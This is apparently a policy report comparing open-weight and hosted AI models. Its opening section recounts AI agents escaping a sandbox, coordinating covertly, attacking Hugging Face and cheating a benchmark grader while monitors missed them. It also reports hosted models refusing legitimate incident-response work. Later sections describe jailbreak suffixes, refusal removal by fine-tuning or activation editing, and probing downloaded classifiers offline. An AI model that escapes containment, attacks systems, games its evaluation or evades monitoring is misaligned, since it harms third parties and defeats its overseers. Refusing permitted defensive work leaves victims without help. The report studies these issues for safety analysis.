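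## Safety work without a single provider

Supporters of open weights argue that openness improves safety by allowing work that needs no central provider. Defenders can use open-weight models against attackers, independent researchers can study the weights, developers can share safety tools, and inference hosts can watch for misuse. The evidence is strongest for defensive use, mainly because of an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

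### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) have to find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the classifiers its customers face. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from outside and stores them.

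OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out by finding a flaw that made Artifactory send internet requests for them. They also used Artifactory as a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to ExploitGym. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and the agents exploited two flaws in that process. One let them read a server's files, including passwords, and the other let them run their own commands. They then collected more credentials and spread to other servers.

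*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. Most of the actions failed. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test. OpenAI later found that most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

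| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI responds to an outage and rebuilds Artifactory, but agents find another way out |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face until its staff stop them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
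| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that the company had already done so. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the May sightings were.

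This monitoring failure shows that a company can run models on its own servers, with complete access to their activity, and still miss an attack for days. The test ran under weaker safeguards, so it provides little evidence about how well OpenAI monitors customers.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face needed to know what the intruders had touched, because one overlooked stolen password could have let them back in. Its log had more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly, so it gave the work to language models. It started with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), but they refused much of the work.

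The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, running it on its own machines. The model helped decode most of the agents' disguised commands, reconstruct the order of events, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left its systems.

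CNA's headline, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, slightly overstates what GLM-5.2 did. Hugging Face says it used the model to analyse the attack. The company removed the intruders by closing the flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, as it would have after any other break-in.

Other security workers have had similar trouble. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies towards open-weight models they run themselves. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* describes how Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave the same task to Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was faster, but Kimi needed fewer than half as many calls to outside tools and found a technical clue that Claude missed. This was only one task, and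 Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model, but it suggests that defenders who switch to open weights don't always get worse results.

### Would verified access have been enough?

A provider can't solve the problem by believing everyone who claims to be a defender. CNA notes that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating their work as defence. The obvious alternative is to check people's identities and jobs first, then relax the safeguards for those who pass.

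Anthropic already offered trusted access for its Opus and Sonnet models, but not for Fable, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. If Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack, Opus might have accepted more of the log. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access only after the attack, according to its first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

Both companies have since widened their programmes. According to CyberScoop, in August OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with lower safeguards for work that includes incident response. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, prioritising defenders such as local governments and water systems (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers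 incident response and malware analysis, and both individuals and organisations can apply.

A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore probably get more help from hosted models today, provided it had enrolled in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, almost half the length of the July attack, and warns that approved users may still have requests refused. Security firms need separate approval to work for clients, which takes about another week. Many small organisations depend on such firms because they have no security staff.

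When deciding whether to grant access, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions for a provider, but they exclude some defenders who face real attacks. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its discretion.

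Verified access doesn't remove the privacy problem either. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can detect misuse. Hugging Face would have had to send out a detailed log of its own weaknesses. It could have changed the stolen passwords first, but the log would still have shown how its internal systems fitted together. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would help.

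The July attack also gave defenders a more unusual reason to have their own model. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, which also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems that month. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to an OpenAI model that week, it would have been relying on a company that did not yet know about either intrusion. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data, but Hugging Face could not have known that at the time.

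Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and says this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further on X and called for powerful models without restrictions for all defenders. The company's advice fits the evidence better than his call does. Verified access would have prevented many of the refusals, but a downloaded model also works for people who have no time to apply, fail the checks or can't let their data leave their systems.

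That backup would disappear if governments banned the models that defenders rely on. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models it had originally tried. He accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later. Running the model on isolated machines stops it from sending data elsewhere, but doesn't guarantee that its analysis is trustworthy.

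Hugging Face also had powerful machines and staff who knew how to use them. A small hospital would probably have to send its logs to an inference host, and would lose the privacy advantage.

### Research that needs the weights

A researcher using a hosted model can send it questions and study the answers, but one who has the weights can also see how the model's internal numbers change from one request to the next, alter some of them, and calculate which small change to a request would make a refusal less likely. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available.

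Some of this research has helped hosted models too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of apparently meaningless characters that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models, including ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers told the providers before publishing, which gave them a chance to block the strings. Researchers have since used attacks of this kind to test new defences.

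Another example is jailbreak rapid response, a method that Peng and colleagues developed by retraining Llama Guard, Meta's openly released safety classifier, and tested partly on open-weight models. Any provider can use the same procedure to repair a private classifier. Brown and colleagues, using open models as monitors, found that examining a user's history can expose attacks that look harmless one request at a time. Only companies that keep such histories can apply that finding, and most of them run hosted models. Open-weight research therefore often does the most good on hosted models, because their providers can install a repair for every user.

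Safety research on open-weight models can also help attackers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models and found that a single pattern in each model's internal activations largely controlled whether it refused requests. This showed researchers how shallow refusal training can be, but it also gave people an easy way to remove refusals without further training. The probe in Anthropic's latest classifier system uses a related idea for defence, but Anthropic could have developed it without public weights because it has the weights of its own models.

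Outsiders can do some research without public weights, as the studies of providers' fine-tuning services showed. Companies can also invite them to investigate. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the July agents, and they published 91 pages on how the agents had collaborated. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the week in which OpenAI finally noticed the problem. Researchers who download a model can choose their own questions, though they can't see how other people use it.

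### Shared classifiers and attack examples

Most developers can't afford a team that investigates attackers, but they can download a classifier, such as Llama Guard or one of Google's ShieldGemma models, and put it between their users and their model. If they also have a public collection of successful attacks, they can retrain the classifier as Peng and colleagues did. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, it can protect a product built on almost any model.

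A tool like Llama Guard needs regular retraining. The published version did poorly in the test by Brown and colleagues, so a small company that installs it and never updates it gets much weaker protection than one that keeps retraining it.

Another weakness of public classifiers is that attackers can download them too. An attacker can test thousands of versions of a request on their own computer and send the real service only one that passes. If the classifier were hosted and 1% of versions passed, 1,000 attempts would produce about 990 blocked requests that the provider could notice. A developer can reduce this risk by privately retraining the public classifier, so that the attacker's copy no longer matches the one in use.

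Public collections of jailbreaks are likely to contain older attacks and ones that researchers designed. Providers hold the largest records of real misuse but have good reasons not to release them. The records contain customers' conversations, and publishing a new jailbreak is dangerous until other companies have blocked it.

Shared examples of harmless work could be just as useful. The public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Peng and colleagues used probably contains few intrusion logs. If attack victims published logs with sensitive details removed, developers could use them to test whether a classifier blocks incident responders. Attackers would also learn what a responder's requests look like, so providers would still need to check who was asking.

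### What inference hosts can see

An inference host sees its customers' requests and chooses which version of a model to run, so it could in principle use nearly all the methods that a hosted provider uses. If a few hosts handled most open-weight use, they could restore much of the central control that developers give up.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the share of open-weight model use that passes through hosts. Download figures don't show it, because a host can answer millions of requests from a single download, and other downloads may never be used. CNA reports that GLM-5.2 rose quickly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, but those charts cover only OpenRouter's users. Casper and colleagues say that the use of open-weight models is hard to track in general.

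The share of use that hosts see probably depends heavily on the model's size. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, so most of its users need a host or a company with its own machines. Many models with their refusals removed are small enough to run on a laptop. Hosts may therefore see a large part of ordinary business use but much less of the misuse that needs only a small model.

Businesses are adding to the open-weight use that hosting companies could see. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. After such a switch, Anthropic and OpenAI can no longer see the requests. A hosting company can see them instead, unless the business runs the models itself, in which case nobody outside the business can.

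Even less evidence exists about what hosts record or do about misuse. No host seems to have published case studies and ban figures as detailed as Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell whether hosts regularly act on misuse. Hosts also have commercial reasons to do little. They compete to sell access to the same models, monitoring costs money, and some customers choose open weights because they don't want a company reading their requests. If a host is strict, customers who misuse its models may just move to a more lenient one.

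Governments could reduce that problem by requiring every large host to check its customers' identity and report serious misuse. This would affect attackers who need the largest models and can't afford the hardware to run them, but not those who run a model at home, use a host in another country, or rent bare machines whose owner can see the computing load but not the requests.

Records at computing companies can still help after an attack. While fighting off the July intruders, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the program the agents had taken over on Modal's platform. The company used these logs to reconstruct the attack, including the many failed attempts.

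### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter's comparison with open-source software depends on many people being able to find and repair flaws. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that people can fix the weaknesses in open models because they can see them. He was responding to Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, who had said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

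The July attack used a flaw in Artifactory, software made by JFrog. Following the usual practice, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, and JFrog fixed it. Every company that installs the new version is protected from attacks that use the flaw, whatever model the attacker has.

Flaws are harder to locate in a language model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often find the faulty line of code and change it. A model's harmful behaviour may depend on millions of weights that also contribute to useful behaviour, and nobody can find it by reading them. Casper and colleagues write that it is still unclear how the contents of the training data shape the abilities a model develops. They add that developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that they filtered the data badly, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

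Other people's changes are also harder to check. Programmers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but fine-tuning may slightly alter billions of weights, and no reviewer can tell from the numbers alone whether a change added a backdoor. Casper and colleagues warn that such tampering is a greater danger when many parties handle a model, as often happens with open-weight models.

Even if a model's flaws were easy to find and repair, the comparison with software updates would fail for deliberate misuse. A software update works because the person at risk installs it, but when someone uses a model to attack others, the attacker would have to install the repair.

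OpenAI had never published the weights of the research model that did most of the damage in the July attack. After the attack, it could therefore shut the model down, encrypt it and restrict access to it without relying on anyone else to install a fix.

### Does broad access favour defenders?

In his July statement, Amodei objected to the claim that broad access necessarily gives defenders the advantage, though he did not deny that open weights can help them. Delangue is more optimistic. In a comment on the attack, which OpenAI included in its own statement, he said that solving AI safety would take "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik made a more specific case for access, telling CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

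Olejnik's argument is strong when attackers already have an equivalent model. Refusing to read Hugging Face's logs did not protect anyone, because the people asking were the victims and the attack had already happened. The argument is weaker as a reason to publish a more capable model, because attackers would gain something new too.

Whether a new model helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each needs it to do. GLM-5.2 could analyse an attack, but it never completed a whole chain of attack steps in Irregular's tests. At that level of ability, its release may well have helped defenders more, although attackers could also use it to find individual flaws.

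That advantage may not last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to be as capable as its July agents soon. Attackers could then carry out the whole attack with a downloaded model, while defenders who already had good tools for reading logs would gain less from better models. Better models would also help defenders find flaws before an attack, but this would protect them only if they had the time and staff to repair the flaws.

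Amodei's counterexample of biology is still strong. Hugging Face could close its software flaws and replace its passwords within days, but nobody can test and manufacture a new vaccine that fast.

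## Google's Gemma as a test case

Comparing hosted and open-weight models usually also means comparing companies. Anthropic and Moonshot work under different laws and have different customers, so hosting can't explain every difference in how people misuse their models. Google sells access to its hosted Gemini models and also publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. Following the same misuse through both products shows more clearly what a company loses when it publishes weights.

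### What Google publishes

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and the fourth generation, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026. Google added a fifth size in June and had not released a newer generation by November. In *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, Google Cloud's chief evangelist, Seroter (2026), wrote that Gemma 4 came from the same research as Gemini 3, which Google hosts.

The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, it takes up 19.2 gigabytes when compressed, and the smallest model needs less than one gigabyte. A home graphics card that could hold only 2% of Kimi K3 can hold all of this Gemma model. Few people need an inference host to run it, so hosts can't replace much of the monitoring that Google gives up.

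Google doesn't publish Gemma 4's training data, so the model is open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense, although Google chose a standard open-source licence for it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, describes the data sources only in broad terms, such as public websites in education, government, law and research. It also states that Gemini 3 models wrote some of the training data, and that Google trains AI models on data that includes chats with its Gemini apps. AIAL's *gemma 4*, an outside evaluation, gave the summary a C for transparency and a C for usefulness.

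### The old terms of use

Using Gemma 3 or an earlier version means accepting a contract, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*. It forbids illegal use and everything listed in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), including material about child sexual abuse and other "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". Anyone who passes on a copy, altered or not, must bind the next user to the same limits. The limits also cover new models trained to imitate Gemma.

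Under the contract, running Gemma as an online service counts as distribution, so inference hosts must impose Google's limits on their own customers.

If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user then has to delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It can do this for copies of Gemma on its own servers by refusing a customer's requests. But the contract specifies no technical means of switching off a model on somebody's laptop, where the weights run without contacting Google. To act against someone with a private copy, Google would first have to learn of the breach and identify the person. It could then sue in Santa Clara County, California, the contract's venue for all disputes.

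### What Google gave up with Apache 2.0

Gemma 4 comes under Apache 2.0, a licence long used for ordinary software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. It lists no forbidden uses, and Google can't withdraw the permission, even from someone who uses the model for fraud. DataNorth's *Google releases Gemma 4* notes that there is no longer an acceptable-use policy to enforce.

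Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says that developers want to modify models freely, run them privately, and know their rights without working through "prescriptive terms of service". It also says that open technology is good for Google. The old terms could well have put off companies whose lawyers didn't want to study a contract Google had written for its own models.

The change in terms makes almost no difference to a determined criminal, who would have ignored the old terms too, and fraud with Gemma 4 is still a crime. Google mainly loses influence over the law-abiding companies between it and the criminal. If an inference host served an application built for scams, Google could threaten to end the host's right to run Gemma 3, and a legitimate business would probably comply. With Gemma 4, Google can only ask the host to apply its own rules or report the matter to the authorities. Someone who publishes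 an altered Gemma 4 also no longer has to pass on any limits on its use.

Google could put a future Gemma under stricter terms, but not the copies of Gemma 4 that people already have. The old contract still covers ShieldGemma, Google's family of safety classifiers. A company that uses ShieldGemma to filter the output of Gemma 4 has therefore agreed to stricter rules for the filter than for the model.

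### One fraud, two products

Suppose someone wants to write thousands of personalized emails that appear to come from the recipients' banks. This takes fluent writing but no rare knowledge, so either product is good enough.

To use Gemini, the fraudster needs an account or a key and must accept Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids using its services for illegal activities. Older versions of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* list the data the company collects from paying developers, including login details, network addresses, device identifiers, the length of each request, and a record of each time a safety filter was triggered. Google could use such records to link several accounts to one person, as Anthropic's investigators do.

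Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page about enforcement, says that automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, such as scams and attempts to get round safety protections. If they confirm a violation, Google notifies the user. Users who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to the AI products or to their whole Google account. Notice is fair to someone who broke a rule by accident, but a fraudster who receives it learns that he needs to change his method or his account.

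Google can threaten a person's whole Google account, a power Anthropic doesn't have. This threat probably deters ordinary customers much more than criminals, who can use accounts they don't care about. It also makes a false positive far more harmful, since an innocent person could lose more than access to a chatbot. Users can appeal, though only to Google. The help page gives no figures for violations, restrictions or successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

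Google can then improve its filters for every Gemini customer, but it may not be free to train them on what the fraudster wrote. In a 2024 version of its terms, Google promised not to use paying customers' prompts or answers to improve its products. If that promise covers safety classifiers, Google's engineers would have to write their own examples of the scam. Work by Peng and colleagues suggests this is manageable, because they had a language model generate most of their training examples.

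The fraudster can download Gemma 4. The Hugging Face page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* showed about 800,000 downloads in one month. Google doesn't see his requests or the model's refusals, and if the model refuses to write the emails, he can look for a version with the refusals removed.

Google might still hear about him from somebody else. Google DeepMind lets people report misuse, and in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* the company commits to "monitoring downstream model usage". It can monitor the altered models and applications that people publish, but not a model on a private computer. Even if a bank's investigators traced the emails to Gemma and gave Google the man's name, the company could only close his Google account and help the police, and he would still have the model.

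Google also offers a third route by running Gemma for customers through the same programming interface as Gemini. As the inference host, Google can refuse a customer much as it does with Gemini, but the fraudster has no reason to choose this route.

Gemma also makes Google's bans from Gemini less effective. Someone whom Google has banned for writing scam emails can download Gemma from Hugging Face for free, and it writes them well. The ban would prevent more harm if he wanted something that only Gemini could do.

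### The withdrawal from AI Studio

In November 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, one of its hosted products, after a complaint by Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. She had found that Gemma invented an accusation when asked whether she had been accused of rape. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that the accuser in Gemma's answer was a state trooper who never existed, and that the accusation concerned events during a 1998 campaign. Gemma added links to news articles that were also false.

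Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. The company said that it had made Gemma for developers and that other people had been using the site to ask factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

Google's explanation of who should use AI Studio is reasonable, but removing Gemma from it didn't change the model. A developer could have sent the same question through the API the next day, and someone with a downloaded copy could still ask it now. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes her reply to the company, in which she rejected its claims that such fabrications are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio had reduced the risk enough.

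If Gemini had produced the same falsehood, Google could have retrained it or blocked that kind of question for all users. Google could have done the same for the copies of Gemma on its own servers, but withdrawing the model from AI Studio was quicker. The downloaded copies were the only ones it could not fix.

People who distrust central control can draw a different lesson, because a politician's complaint ended public access to a model on one website, while researchers and companies with their own copies kept their access. However, those copies could still produce the false accusation. Gemma seems to have returned to AI Studio by April 2026, since DataNorth lists the site among the places where Google launched Gemma 4.

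### Google's safety tests

Google says it will release Gemma models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks. It doesn't say what level of risk would stop a release, so the strength of this commitment depends on the tests that inform the decision.

Google published fairly detailed test results in *Gemma 2* (2024). It asked the model multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical dangers and judged its knowledge to be low. It also tested the model's ability to persuade and to hack, and some of the hacking tests required breaking into a practice system. On a separate set of ten long tasks, the largest model completed none, though it reached 22 of the 45 intermediate milestones.

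The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again rated the model's knowledge of these weapons as low. Google added that the release would hardly change the overall risk because people could already download larger open models, which is an argument from marginal risk.

Google published no results on weapons knowledge or hacking for Gemma 4. It reports that the models broke its content policies very rarely, and less often than Gemma 3 did. Those policies cover areas such as hate speech, sexual content, encouragement of suicide and instructions for dangerous activities. Google ran the tests without safety filters, which was the right choice because people can run the models without them. But it tested the models as published and doesn't report trying to remove their refusals by fine-tuning, as a hostile user would. OpenAI did publish such a test for gpt-oss.

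The older results can't replace the missing ones because Gemma improved so much between generations. The table shows Google's own scores for the largest model in each generation.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Difficult tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 4.0% | 36.0% |

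Some of the improvement comes from a new mode in which Gemma 4 reasons at length before it answers, and a misuser can switch that mode on too. A model that has doubled its score in hard science may know considerably more about pathogens, and one that can do a third of these command-line tasks may be of some use to a hacker. Google may have tested for both and found nothing alarming. It says that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, but readers have to trust Google about the results.

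Google has published more about the dangers of Gemini, a hosted model it can withdraw, than about those of Gemma, which it can't withdraw. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google compared a hosted model with its "critical capability levels", thresholds at which it considers a model able to contribute to severe harm. One threshold is for a model that would substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Experts graded the model's written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and the researchers repeated multiple-choice tests 100 times with the answers in different orders. They concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but that its accurate technical detail might make some steps easier.

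Google's thresholds are set out in a company policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Google says it kept the framework's commitments when it released Gemma 4, but does not explain what they require of a model whose weights it intends to publish.

Google DeepMind doesn't describe filtering Gemma's training data for biological threats with anything like the filter O'Brien and colleagues tested. It removed child sexual abuse material at several stages, along with some personal information and content that failed its quality and safety rules. If texts about biological threats stayed in the training data, Gemma's refusals are the main safeguard against users getting whatever the model learned from them.

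### Gemma 4 against stronger models

Google's case for releasing Gemma looks better in a comparison with other models. On Arena, a public website, people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores. If model A has score $R_A$ and model B has score $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

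The table gives some of the scores from 19 June 2026 that Google published in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

| Model | Public weights | Arena score | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 1508 | Not published |
| GLM 5.1 | Yes | 1475 | 744 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 1460 | 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 1456 | 1.6 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 1451 | 31 billion |
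| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 1366 | 27 billion |

By this formula, people would prefer the top hosted model, Claude Fable 5, to Gemma 4 about 58% of the time. That is a small lead, considering that Gemma 4 fits on one graphics card. The scores have a margin of error of four to nine points, so Gemma 4 is practically level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 50 times its size.

These votes are a poor guide to danger, though, because most people on Arena ask everyday questions, which many models now answer well, and nobody there asks a model to spend hours attacking a network. Harder tests show the difference more clearly. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond, while Google reports 84.3% for Gemma 4. The comparison is approximate because different testers ran the models. Google's figures don't compare Gemma 4 with leading models on hacking.

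Gemma's standing among open-weight models also fell quickly. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), the 31-billion-weight model was third on Arena's list of open models when it came out. Eleven weeks later, Google's table had seven open-weight entries above it. A weapons maker or hacker who wanted the best downloadable model would probably have chosen one of those if he had the hardware to run it. Gemma's small size is an advantage for people without that hardware.

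### Research tools and altered versions

Gemma has been useful for safety research, partly because Google publishes tools for it, such as Gemma Scope, which helps researchers understand what happens inside the model. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. Gemma Scope contains small extra networks that break these lists into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. A researcher can see which features are active when Gemma refuses a request, change one, and observe whether the answer changes. The findings may also apply to Gemini, since Google builds the two families from related research, but researchers would need Google's help to check.

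Google also fine-tuned Gemma 3 into an image classifier, which it describes in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). Developers can use it to check the images that users upload to a model or the images that a model generates. Google reports that the classifier did better than GPT-4o mini and an open competitor, LlavaGuard, at applying Google's own safety policies. Google explains in *Safer and Multimodal* that developers can rewrite the classifier's instructions or train it further to suit their product.

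Other companies have built on Gemma in similar ways. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) is a classifier that Nvidia made by fine-tuning a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. It checks text and images, and customers can give it their own policy to enforce. Nvidia didn't have to train a model from scratch or send customers' images to Google. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but it can also turn the model into a safety filter like this one.

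By April 2026 people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants, according to Google. The company doesn't say how many of the variants had lost their safeguards. 10a Labs counted about 11,600 deliberately altered models and repackaged copies on Hugging Face, across all model families, which gives a rough upper limit. Even if all of them had come from Gemma, they would make up less than 12% of its variants. The true share is probably much lower, although 10a Labs will have missed some.

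A low share is only slightly reassuring, because anyone can copy a good altered version, and a model as popular as Gemma almost certainly has one. There is no comparable evidence on how much harm people have done with Gemma. The download figure doesn't show that the harm was small, because nobody could see what most of the people who downloaded the model did with it.

### Why Google can publish Gemma and keep Gemini

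*Gemma 4*, Google's launch post on its developer forum, describes the open Gemma models as complementing Gemini. Google has offered both since 2024, which shows that a company can monitor its strongest models closely and still give away weaker ones. Researchers, hospitals and small firms get a capable model that nobody can take from them, and Google can still block people from using Gemini's stronger capabilities.

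The arrangement also suits Google commercially. A developer who starts with Gemma may later pay for Gemini or rent Google's machines, and Google loses few sales by giving away a weaker model than the one it sells. Publishing Gemini's weights would let other companies sell the same model more cheaply. Google would have reason to keep them private even if it saw no danger in publishing them, so its decision is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks publication would be.

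Google defended releasing Gemma 3 by arguing that people could already download a larger model. The same argument is plausible for Gemma 4, which had several stronger open-weight rivals within weeks of its release. It would fail for a Gemini model that was ahead of every open-weight model, because releasing it would give attackers abilities they could not already download.

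## Release rules based on tested capability

Google publishes Gemma's weights but keeps Gemini on its own servers, and several proposals would set a general rule for such choices. Their supporters think that neither hosting nor open weights is safer for every model, so the decision should depend on what each model can do. Publishing a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have reduces safety little and benefits many people. A model that could help a novice make a known pathogen should stay on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it.

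To apply such a rule, a developer has to find out how dangerous a model could become once other people have it and decide how much danger to accept. It can also host the model for a while to see what users do with it before releasing the weights, which it can't undo.

### Fine-tuning a model for harm

Most safety tests of open-weight models cover only the published version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers also trained private copies to be as dangerous as they could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

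They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with dangerous requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss further with a web browser and a collection of expert questions. Early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges from competitions and blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

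OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach a level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so it compared the altered model with o3.

One of the biology tests asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, so a developer who tested only the version meant for publication would have learned almost nothing about what the altered copy could do. The altered copy was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio,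 a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The hacking results were more reassuring. Extra training barely helped, mainly because the model failed through general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of five simulated networks without hints. That reassurance lasted only until 2026, when Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

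Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. They probably overstated the increase, because they had not fine-tuned the rival models, such as DeepSeek R1, for harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI then published the weights.

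### How far to trust the result

Scoring below o3 left a smaller safety margin than it might seem. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, notes that o3 was itself close to the High level. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA, so the margin depended heavily on one skill, finding errors in protocols.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see a model's scores but not how close those scores came to stopping its release.

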